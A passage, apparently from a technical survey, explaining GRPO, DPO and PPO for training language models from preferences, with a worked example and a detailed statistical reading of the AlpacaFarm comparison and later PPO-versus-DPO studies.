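*DeepSeekMath* drops the value model because it is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The paper adds that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

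GRPO also takes the KL penalty out of the reward and puts it directly into the loss. At each token the penalty is

q − log q − 1, where q = π_SFT(y_t | s_t) / π(y_t | s_t)

PPO estimates the KL divergence from the SFT model with a plain log-ratio, which is negative whenever the sampled token has become less likely than it was under the SFT model, even though the divergence itself is never negative. GRPO's estimator has the same average but is never negative.

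For *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek drew 64 answers per question and made only one update per batch. During that update the current policy is still identical to π_old, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. This makes GRPO close to REINFORCE with a group baseline. Lambert notes that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

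Because of that division, GRPO gives four answers that score 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 the same advantages as four that score 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the reward model can't reliably tell the first four apart, GRPO makes full-sized updates based on noise, whereas RLOO's updates shrink with the score gaps.

When all the answers to a prompt get the same score, both methods give each answer an advantage of zero. This is rare with a reward model but common with a checker that returns only 0 or 1. If a policy solves a problem nine times in ten, four samples will all be correct 66% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing except the KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO on formal proofs, deals with this by collecting answers with non-zero advantages until they fill a batch.

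GRPO suits tasks with checkable answers, but DeepSeek also used it to train a general-purpose model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### DPO: training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known form of the best policy under the KL-penalised objective:

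π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), the total of the weights over all possible answers, so Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. Putting what remains into the ordinary loss for training a reward model gives a loss for training the policy itself:

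loss = −log σ( β · log [π(y₊ | x) / π_SFT(y₊ | x)] − β · log [π(y₋ | x) / π_SFT(y₋ | x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. The policy also serves as a reward model, because an answer can be scored by β times the log of the ratio between the probability the policy gives it and the probability the SFT model gives it.

At the start of training the policy equals the SFT model, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The update then follows

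β · σ(score of y₋ − score of y₊) · [∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is large for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and small for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

DPO can require large changes in the odds between two answers, but these amount to small changes per token. With β = 0.1, the value Dubois and colleagues used, a score gap of 1 means a 22,000-fold change in the odds. Spread over two answers of 100 tokens each, that is a change of about 5% in each token's probability.

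DPO needs only two models in memory, the policy and the SFT model. It is also simpler to program than PPO and has fewer settings to tune. The saving in computing time was modest in AlpacaFarm. One pass of DPO took under three hours on four A100 processors, while PPO reached its best result in under two hours on eight, though PPO also needed a reward model.

DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so a policy can minimise it while favouring an answer outside the pairs, as Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Suppose the SFT model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero. A policy with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 achieves that, but so does one with 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which gives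 an answer no judge has seen 90% of the time. The KL-penalised objective rules out the second policy because it forbids any answer the SFT model would never give. Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero, and the example shows only that DPO's loss allows such a policy, not that training will find it. But the risk is specific to training on fixed pairs. PPO samples from the policy as it changes, so if the policy drifts towards answers the SFT model would be unlikely to give, the KL penalty lowers their reward.

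The pairs also go out of date as the policy changes, because DPO never samples new answers. Iterative DPO repeatedly draws new answers from the latest policy, labels them with a reward model and trains on them. This brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid. If the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result in place of π_SFT, so that the starting point at least resembles the source of the data.

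### One example with four answers

Suppose a policy gives four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Expert iteration trains on A alone. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other three answers from each answer's score, so A gets 2 − (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2 and B gets 1 − (2 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0.67. GRPO subtracts the average of all four scores, 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, 1.12, so A gets 1.5/1.12 = 1.34.

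The table shows the weight on each answer's log-probability before and after the reward model makes one mistake, giving B a score of 2.5.

| Answer | Expert iteration | RLOO | GRPO | Expert iteration, B misjudged | RLOO, B misjudged | GRPO, B misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 2) | 1 | 2 | 1.34 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| B (score 1, misjudged as 2.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.14 |
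| C (score 0) | 0 | −0.67 | −0.45 | 0 | −1.17 | −0.61 |
| D (score −1) | 0 | −2 | −1.34 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.31 |

After the mistake, expert iteration trains only on B, even though A is better. RLOO and GRPO also wrongly favour B over A, but they still raise both good answers and lower both bad ones. They keep most of the information in the four scores because every answer contributes to the update. When Ahmadian and colleagues added noise to the scores, it likewise hurt RAFT more than RLOO.

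A worse mistake by the reward model does more damage. If it gives D the 2.5 instead, RLOO's weights for A, B, C and D are 0.83, −0.5, −1.83 and 1.5. D, the worst answer, gets the strongest push upwards, and B, a good answer, becomes less likely. Expert iteration trains on D alone. RLOO still raises A, but its update is poor overall.

DPO trains only on pairs, so the effect of a judge's mistake depends on which answers are paired. If A is the best of four answers, A to D, and the judge compares it with D, misjudging B has no effect. If the judge compares A with B and wrongly prefers B, DPO raises B and lowers A. RLOO can also lower a good answer, but only if that answer's score is below the average score of the others.

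### Settings that decide whether PPO works

PPO has many settings, and a poor choice can leave the policy worse than the SFT model it started from. Xu and colleagues showed this with CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. They gave each model five attempts per problem and measured the share of introductory problems it solved at least once. The SFT model solved 38.6%, and PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the model used for the KL penalty raised it to 44.4%.

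The same changes made little difference on a dialogue task, where a separate reward model scored the SFT model at 0.532, plain PPO at 0.706 and the full version at 0.718. A reward model's score is weaker evidence than a program passing its tests, but the contrast suggests that the changes matter most on hard tasks, where one batch may contain few correct answers.

The value model's starting point matters because a poor baseline adds noise from the first update. Dubois and colleagues found that copying the reward model worked much better than copying the SFT model, at least for raising the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, also starts the value model from a reward model. The copy still needs a lot of training to predict final scores from partial answers, because a reward model is trained only on complete ones. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward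 model's output was −4.87 after the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end, so the first output was useless as a prediction of the final score. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a version of PPO that trains the value model alone for a while before updating the policy.

Normalising advantages means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the size of updates steady as the rewards change. Existing code often did this separately for each minibatch, the small portion of a batch used for one gradient step. Dubois and colleagues found that this made training unstable when minibatches were small, so they normalised over the whole batch. A small minibatch may contain only good answers. Subtracting the average advantage then makes some of their advantages negative, so PPO makes those good answers less likely.

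A larger batch makes the average over sampled answers more accurate. Increasing it from 64 answers to 512 reduces the random error by a factor of about 2.8. Dubois and colleagues settled on 512 answers per PPO step and went through them twice in minibatches of 256, giving four gradient updates before the policy generates new answers.

Small programming choices can also undermine the method. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, makes the same model give a token a different probability each time. The ratio then differs from 1 before any update, and the KL estimates become unreliable, so Huang and colleagues turned dropout off. They also warn against using the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill unused space in a batch, because training code that ignores the filler then ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop.

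The right KL coefficient, β, depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. Dubois and colleagues chose 0.02 for PPO on human preferences and 0.002 for PPO on simulated ones, partly because the two reward models' scores had different scales. Some teams avoid the problem by rescaling the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 before training. Others adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) lists among the differences between PPO implementations.

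Both of AlpacaFarm's values of β are small. At β = 0.02, a one-point lead in reward should multiply an answer's odds over another by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A policy that reached this optimum would almost always give the answer the reward model scores highest, even when that score is mistaken. The number of training steps therefore did much to keep the policy near the SFT model. Dubois and colleagues ran PPO for 390 steps, or ten passes through 20,000 instructions, but the win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps, within about two passes. Because of over-optimisation, the reward model's score cannot be used to decide when to stop training.

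## A controlled comparison on open-ended instructions: AlpacaFarm

On 22 May 2023, Dubois and colleagues at Stanford University announced AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for testing methods that learn from preferences. They reported that simpler methods that had worked well in other domains, such as reward conditioning, did no better on instructions than the SFT model they started from. PPO raised that model's win rate against Davinci003 from 44% to 55%, as judged by crowdworkers. The claim that several simple methods fail on open-ended instructions comes from this comparison.

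### Design

Every method started from LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in February 2023. The training data came from Alpaca, 52,000 instructions with example answers that another Stanford project had generated with Davinci003. Dubois and colleagues used 10,000 of the examples for SFT. For the preference pairs, they took another 10,000 instructions and sampled both answers from the SFT model. Another 20,000 instructions were prompts for methods that need new samples, such as PPO and expert iteration. They kept 2,000 for tuning and left the rest unused.

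All the methods started from the same model and used the same 10,000 judgements, so differences in their results should come from the algorithms and their settings.

The 805 test instructions come from five public collections: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Dubois and colleagues chose this mixture to resemble real use. According to their slides, a public demo of an Alpaca model had received about 300,000 queries in one week of March 2023, but the terms of use did not allow them to publish any. They picked 200 of these queries by hand and scored the same systems on them and on the public mixture. The two sets of win rates correlated closely (r² = 0.97).

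Davinci003 generated the SFT examples and was also the opponent in every test, so the SFT model was compared with the model it had learned to imitate.

The group ran the comparison in two versions. In the simulated version, OpenAI models with 13 prompts labelled the training pairs and judged the test answers. Five of the prompts ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. The group flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of human judges, but left the test judgements unchanged. In the human version, crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk did both jobs. Thirty-four people took a 25-question qualification test, and the group kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time.

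Labelling the training pairs cost about $3,000, and judging one model on the test instructions cost $242. Both come to about 30 cents per comparison, which suggests that each pair got a single judgement.

Dubois and colleagues first tested six methods: PPO, best-of-n sampling, expert iteration, Quark, Binary FeedME and binary reward conditioning. A revision of the paper dated January 2024 also includes DPO, which is missing from the conference version and the October 2023 slides.

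### Results

The table gives each method's win rate against Davinci003. Language models provide both the labels and the test judgements in the simulated columns, while crowdworkers provide both in the human columns.

| Method | Simulated win rate (%) | Gain over SFT | Human win rate (%) | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | – | 44.3 | – |
| PPO | 46.8 | +10.1 | 55.1 | +10.8 |
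| DPO | 46.8 | +10.1 | Not tested | – |
| Best-of-n sampling | 45.0 | +8.3 | 50.7 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration, one round | 41.9 | +5.2 | 45.7 | +1.4 |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | +2.5 | 40.7 | −3.6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | −0.1 | 37.9 | −6.4 |
| Quark, top bin only | 35.6 | −1.1 | Not tested | – |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | −4.3 | Not tested | – |

The group left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human version because both had done badly during development. The best-of-n row is labelled best-of-1,024, but a second table in the paper gives a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16, so the human figure in that row is probably for best-of-16.

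SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the base model. LLaMA 7B without any fine-tuning won 11.3% of simulated comparisons and 6.5% of human ones, and SFT on 10,000 examples raised these win rates by 25 and 38 points. Training on all 52,000 examples did not clearly improve the model further, since the simulated judges scored it slightly higher and the crowdworkers slightly lower. PPO did improve on the 10,000-example SFT model, using 10,000 comparisons and 20,000 unlabelled prompts.

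Nobody compared PPO's answers directly with the SFT model's, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate based on how each did against Davinci003. PPO's odds of winning were 1.23 to 1 and the SFT model's were 0.80 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 1.54, so crowdworkers would prefer PPO's answer to the SFT model's about 61% of the time, a solid improvement.

The announcement also said, on weak evidence, that PPO outperformed ChatGPT. ChatGPT won 52.9% of its human comparisons, 2.2 points less than PPO, which is within the noise. With the simulated judges, ChatGPT won 61.4% and PPO 46.8%. The group had also told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In AlpacaEval, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, ChatGPT without that limit won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model 44%.

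### Which gaps exceed the noise

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of √(1.7² + 1.7²) = 2.4 points. The next table divides the main gaps by 2.4. Chance is an unlikely explanation for values above 2, which correspond to gaps of about 5 points or more.

| Comparison | Human gap (points) | In standard errors | Simulated gap (points) | In standard errors |
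|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO over SFT | 10.8 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Best-of-n over SFT | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Expert iteration over SFT | 1.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FeedME over SFT | −6.4 | −2.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| PPO over best-of-n | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| PPO over expert iteration | 9.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Best-of-n over expert iteration | 5.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

PPO and best-of-n sampling clearly beat SFT in both versions. Expert iteration's gain of 1.4 points with human labels is well within the noise, while its simulated gain is just large enough to distinguish from noise. The two gains average 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Expert iteration probably helped a little, but the experiment can't establish that it helped with human labels.

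The ranking of PPO and best-of-n sampling is also uncertain. PPO scored higher both times, but by less than 2 standard errors. Detecting a true gap of two points with this design would require about 5,000 test instructions, six times as many as AlpacaFarm used.

Crowdworkers rated FeedME 6.4 points below the SFT model and best-of-n sampling 6.4 points above it, so FeedME did worse than the usual summary of the study implies. Simulated judging showed no change for FeedME. Reward conditioning may also have done some harm, since it lost 4.3 points in simulation, or 1.8 standard errors.

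The gains in human evaluation all depend on one measurement of the SFT model. If its 44.3% was two points too high by chance, expert iteration really gained 3.4 points, PPO gained 12.8, and FeedME lost only 4.4. The lower score of the SFT model trained on five times as many examples hints at such an error, since more examples should not make a model worse.

Choosing the best setting has the opposite effect. With human labels, AlpacaFarm tested three lengths of PPO training and three values of n each for best-of-n sampling and expert iteration. If three settings are equally good, the highest of their measured win rates will be about 1.4 points too high on average. That is about the size of expert iteration's entire gain with human labels, but PPO's gain is far too large to be explained this way.

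These standard errors cover the choice of test instructions and the judges' inconsistency, but not variation between training runs. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, checked this for PPO. They scored the released models again with the simulated judges, getting 37.0% for SFT and 46.7% for PPO. They then ran PPO three times themselves, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.2% of the total. The three runs averaged 47.5% with a standard error of 0.2, so PPO's gain in AlpacaFarm was not due to one lucky run. No one has checked the other methods this way on the same data and judges.

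### Is the reward model the key ingredient?

FeedME and reward conditioning learn directly from the preference pairs, and neither beat the SFT model. Dubois and colleagues concluded that learning a reward model "may be an important ingredient". At the time, all three methods that had improved on SFT used one.

The results for DPO and Quark undermine this reading. DPO has no separate reward model and trains on the same pairs as FeedME, yet its simulated win rate equals PPO's. Quark used the same reward model as PPO and still finished below SFT. Its samples scored higher and higher during training, but the judges did not like the resulting answers any better. In the simulated version, a separate reward model was therefore neither necessary for a gain nor enough to produce one.

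One could defend the original suggestion by counting DPO's implicit reward as a reward model. Every method that gained would then have one. But Quark has one too, so something else must explain the difference between its results and PPO's.

Neither the extra instructions nor sampling from the improving policy explains the results in the table any better. The methods with a reward model had 20,000 extra instructions to sample from, while FeedME and reward conditioning used only the 10,000 in the preference data, but so did DPO. Quark samples from the improving policy and DPO doesn't, so that can't be what separates the stronger methods from the weaker ones either.

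The ranking divides cleanly by training loss. Expert iteration, FeedME, reward conditioning and Quark all train the model to imitate selected or labelled answers, and they take the bottom four places. PPO and DPO, which also make bad answers less likely, tie for first. Best-of-n sampling, which does not change the model, comes just behind them. This pattern is a hypothesis to test in other experiments, because the comparison covers only seven methods and the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

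DPO and PPO also may not be truly tied, even though their scores are identical. The difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so either method could be ahead by 4 or 5 points. The group never trained DPO on human labels.

### How evenly the methods were treated

A fair ranking needs each method in a reasonably good form. Here the methods differ, and the differences mostly favour PPO.

Dubois and colleagues were mainly struck by how much worse expert iteration did than best-of-n sampling, whose outputs it was trained to copy. It kept 63% of best-of-n's gain in simulation (5.2 of 8.3 points) and 22% with human labels (1.4 of 6.4), though noise makes both percentages very rough. They also come from one model and a single round of expert iteration. Researchers working on proofs and mathematics usually repeat the cycle, and further rounds might have closed some of the gap.

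AlpacaFarm changed how Quark uses its bins and pool. It also dropped Quark's entropy penalty, a term meant to keep the output varied, because even small amounts made the text much less fluent. A test on a simple sentiment task suggested that a stronger KL penalty would make up for any fluency lost by using one bin. The 35.6% win rate is for this modified version, and the study reports no win rate for Lu and colleagues' original method.

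The group also tuned PPO in more detail than the other methods, including how they initialized its value model and used win rate to choose a stopping point. In an early version of the paper, they reported at least three tuning runs for every method and warned that more careful tuning might change the comparison between PPO and alternatives such as expert iteration and Quark.

The LoRA experiments show how much a single setting can matter. Sun and colleagues found that leaving one scaling factor at its default value lowered PPO's win rate by about 6 points, more than half of its gain over SFT. The win rate ranged from 46.7% to 49.8% across different formulas for the KL penalty, and was 48.2% with no penalty. Those differences are as large as the simulated gap between PPO and best-of-n sampling. A method the group tuned only lightly could easily be several points below its best.

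Poor tuning is a more likely reason for Quark's failure than for FeedME's. Quark has many settings and was designed for a different task. FeedME is ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 answers, with little to adjust beyond the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

### What each method cost

Dubois and colleagues paid $62.88 for two hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, or about $31 an hour. Training the reward model took one hour. The costs in the table combine these figures with the training times they reported. Most of those times are upper limits, so most of the costs are too.

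| Method | Processor-hours, including any reward model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME or reward conditioning | 8 | $31 |
| DPO | 12 | $47 |
| PPO, up to its best point | 24 | $94 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | $189 |
| Best-of-n sampling | 8 | $31, plus 16 answers for every request |

Expert iteration used about twice as much compute as PPO, because it had to sample many answers before training could begin, and it improved the model less. PPO's figure slightly understates the compute needed in practice, since it counts only the training steps up to peak performance. To identify that peak, a developer has to train past it and have judges compare several versions of the model.

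These sums are all small compared with the $3,000 for human labels, and the difference in computing cost between DPO and PPO is about 2% of that bill. Computing is a larger share of the total when the labels are simulated. The language models' judgements for the training pairs and one evaluation cost about $70 together, so a complete PPO experiment, including SFT, cost just under $200.

Memory can be a tighter limit than money. Full PPO training needed eight A100s at once. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer used LoRA to run it on two in about ten hours. This took 20 processor-hours, no fewer than the original, but a small laboratory is much more likely to have two A100s than eight.

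### Do simulated judges predict human ones?

Three of the seven methods have only simulated results, so the ranking depends partly on whether the simulator can be trusted. On single comparisons, the simulated test judges agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the systems' simulated and human win rates, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this agreement comes from easy cases, such as GPT-4 at the top and the untuned LLaMA 7B at the bottom, where any sensible judge would place them. Among the six systems the group trained, the correlation is 0.94, and the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The simulated judges ranked the larger SFT model above the smaller one, while the crowdworkers did the reverse.

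Four of those six systems learned from preference pairs. They rank in the same order in both versions, with PPO first, then best-of-n sampling, expert iteration and FeedME. Two unrelated rankings of four items would match one time in 24, so this is fair evidence that the simulator can rank methods correctly. It is less reliable for measuring the size of the gains. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in one version and 1.4 in the other, and FeedME lost nothing in one and 6.4 points in the other, although noise could account for much of both discrepancies.

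In a separate, harder test, the group had crowdworkers judge answers from the best PPO model trained on simulated labels, rather than retraining each method on human labels. They also trained PPO on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without the random flips. The table includes these results alongside the others. The simulated score for the human-trained model comes from Sun, Gupta and Iyyer.

| Model | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
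|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.7 | 44 |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 46.8 | 43 |
| PPO on consistent GPT-4 labels | – | 50 |
| PPO on human labels | 46.7 | 55 |

PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels gained 10 points with the simulated judges but nothing with human judges, while PPO trained on human labels gained about 10 points with both. (The released model trained on human labels, which Sun and colleagues scored, had trained for only 20 steps, so it may not be the one that reached 55%.) The simulator ranked the methods well, but a high score from its judges did not guarantee that people would like a particular model's answers.

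The most likely cause is the label noise. If the simulated judges agree with the human majority 65% of the time and a quarter of their labels are then flipped, agreement falls to about 57%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The group added the noise because without it the simulator did not reproduce the over-optimisation they saw with human labels. They accept the trade-off and recommend the noisy simulator for choosing a method and a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

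With the same algorithm, scores in the human column differ by up to 12 points depending on the source of the labels. Replacing expert iteration with PPO on the same human labels added 9.4 points. On this evidence, the source of the labels mattered at least as much as the choice between those two algorithms.

The transfer test also affects how far DPO's 46.8% can be trusted, because that figure comes from the same noisy labels and simulated judges as the PPO model that people found no better than SFT. The simulator has a good record at ranking methods, so DPO would probably also do well with human labels, but AlpacaFarm contains no human judgement of any DPO answer.

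### One small model and single requests

The group fine-tuned only LLaMA 7B. A larger model might produce better answers for expert iteration to train on, or it might start so close to what the judges prefer that no method improves it much. Testing one model size can't show either effect. The group also fixed the amount of feedback at 10,000 pairs, so the results don't show whether FeedME or reward conditioning would catch up if given more pairs.

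The test instructions are fairly simple, single requests. In a conversation, a model also needs other skills, such as remembering an earlier constraint or accepting a correction, and a method that improves first answers could make later ones worse. Answers were limited to 300 tokens, which is too few for long documents and most substantial programs.

The human results reflect the preferences of 13 crowdworkers. In the announcement, Dubois and colleagues stressed that the results were specific to their test data and annotators, and that they did not know how much of the gain came from style and how much from correct content. PPO's answers were more than twice as long as the SFT model's, and both kinds of judge tended to prefer longer answers.

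Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, tried to measure correctness separately from general appeal. They again trained LLaMA 7B on the AlpacaFarm data, with some safety data added, and had a larger model judge the accuracy and completeness of responses. On instructions similar to the training data, SFT, PPO, DPO and the other methods they tested were about equally accurate. On less familiar instructions, DPO was among the best and SFT was the worst. They suggest that higher win rates in earlier work may partly reflect style or brevity. A ten-point lead in win rate did not come with a similar lead in accuracy on familiar instructions, so AlpacaFarm's ranking is best read as a ranking by preference.

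Comparing methods on current models requires a stronger opponent than Davinci003. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. This model is about the size of LLaMA 7B but already follows instructions. It won 96.0% of comparisons before they trained it, 95.7% after training with DPO and 96.1% after training with a relative of REINFORCE, which leaves almost no room to show an improvement. The test can still detect when training makes a model worse, since fine-tuning on preferred answers from an existing dataset lowered the win rate to 86.1%.

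## Later comparisons on instructions and chat

Studies after AlpacaFarm used larger models, better preference data and stronger reward models. They focused on PPO, DPO and closely related methods, so they tested the methods at the top of the 2023 ranking much more thoroughly than those at the bottom.

### PPO against DPO on dialogue, safety and code

In 2024 Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of an assistant's answers. They compared PPO with DPO, iterative DPO and two lesser-known methods, RRHF and PRO, which train the model to imitate the best answer and to give better answers higher probability than worse ones. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's.

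| Method | Wins against SFT (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 | 29 | 13 | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 54 | 33 | 13 | 0.678 |
| DPO | 53 | 31 | 16 | 0.611 |
| PRO | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0.529 |
| RRHF | 29 | 37 | 34 | 0.523 |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42% of the time against DPO and lost 30%. Against iterative DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%. With ties counted as half a win, PPO scores 56% and 54%, a modest lead compared with the wide margin by which both methods beat SFT.

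In AlpacaFarm, the methods that lower the probability of bad answers performed best. RRHF and PRO also do this, but they did no better than SFT in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so lowering that probability is not enough by itself to beat SFT. RRHF and PRO may also have been tuned less, since Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in PPO and DPO.

Results on a second dataset, SafeRLHF, show how much DPO depends on its training data. The starting model, fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO only to 55.4%. The preference pairs contained answers unlike the starting model's own, and fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from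 2.46 to −2.86. Four rounds of iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, at 99.9%, but the answers were less helpful, scoring −2.96 against 1.69 for PPO.

The gap was widest on the APPS programming problems. With the 34-billion-parameter model, iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for SFT and 44.4% for PPO. When none of the model's sampled programs worked, Xu and colleagues gave DPO a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, so part of its training data again came from outside the model. PPO did better relative to SFT as model size increased. It scored 0.6 points below SFT at 7 billion parameters, 2.7 above at 13 billion and 5.8 above at 34 billion.

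### How much comes from the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the data and the reward model. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released SFT model. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, fitting PPO's reward model to the same preference pairs. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

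PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. If the two algorithms were equally good, one or the other would still lead on all five datasets one time in 16. PPO's largest gains were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness.

The two were nearly level on instruction following, with PPO ahead by an average of 0.1 points. This average combines two versions of AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers, with IFEval, in which a program checks constraints such as a word limit. PPO was ahead by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the first version, so it must have done worse on IFEval, by about three points or more.

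The next table shows results for the same starting model after successive changes. UltraFeedback is a synthetic dataset with separate scores for several aspects of each answer. The DPO and first PPO rows use the same number of pairs.

| Training | Average over 11 benchmarks | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | – |
| DPO on HH-RLHF's human comparisons | 57.8 | +1.0 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +3.2 |
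| PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model instead of 13B | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Better data improved the average score more than twice as much as the change of algorithm did. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Dataset size mattered little, as 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer did as well as 158,530 from HH-RLHF.

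AlpacaFarm's human preferences were among the 14 datasets. DPO on 9,686 of these pairs left Tülu 2 at 56.2, slightly below its starting point, and raised its instruction-following score only from 44.2 to 44.5. In AlpacaFarm, PPO on the same preferences had raised LLaMA 7B's win rate by more than ten points. The two results differ in both algorithm and starting model, and Tülu 2 was already much stronger than the model that had written the answers. AlpacaFarm's gains therefore don't reliably predict how much the same labels would improve a better model.

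The larger reward model helped best-of-n sampling far more than it helped PPO. On the benchmarks that require long answers, picking the best of 16 responses gained 5.8 points over SFT with the 13B reward model and 10.3 with the 70B one, while PPO's overall average rose by only 0.6 with the larger model. These figures come from different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be used to judge which method was better. PPO's small gain does show that a more accurate reward model doesn't automatically produce a better policy. Mathematics was the exception. PPO with the 70B reward model and prompts from the test's own training set raised accuracy on school problems from 46% to 62%.

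### Was the SFT baseline too weak?

All these gains are measured from an SFT model, and a poor SFT model makes any later stage look good. Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that this had happened in much work with AI feedback, where a language model replaces the human judge. Developers often fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5, then used the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences, so the second stage had a better source of information as well as a different algorithm.

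To separate the two, they took about 46,000 single requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained several base models in two ways:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, followed by DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%.
2. SFT on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, with no preference training.

Preference training often added more than 10 points to the AlpacaEval win rate of a model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this two-stage method for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, DPO gave little or no improvement over SFT alone. The pattern was the same with Claude as teacher and judge.

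For Mistral 7B, DPO with GPT-4's preferences gained 14.4 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, while SFT on GPT-4's answers gained roughly 20. PPO gained at most 3.4 points, and in one of its five settings it lost 0.9. Sharma and colleagues partly attribute PPO's weak results to a limited computing budget, so these results are weak evidence of how well PPO can perform.

They illustrate the mechanism with a simulated problem that has 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and a weak student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gives a better result than learning from perfect preferences between the student's answers, because the student rarely produces an excellent answer for the judge to prefer. If the student's samples included answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could make the student better than the teacher.

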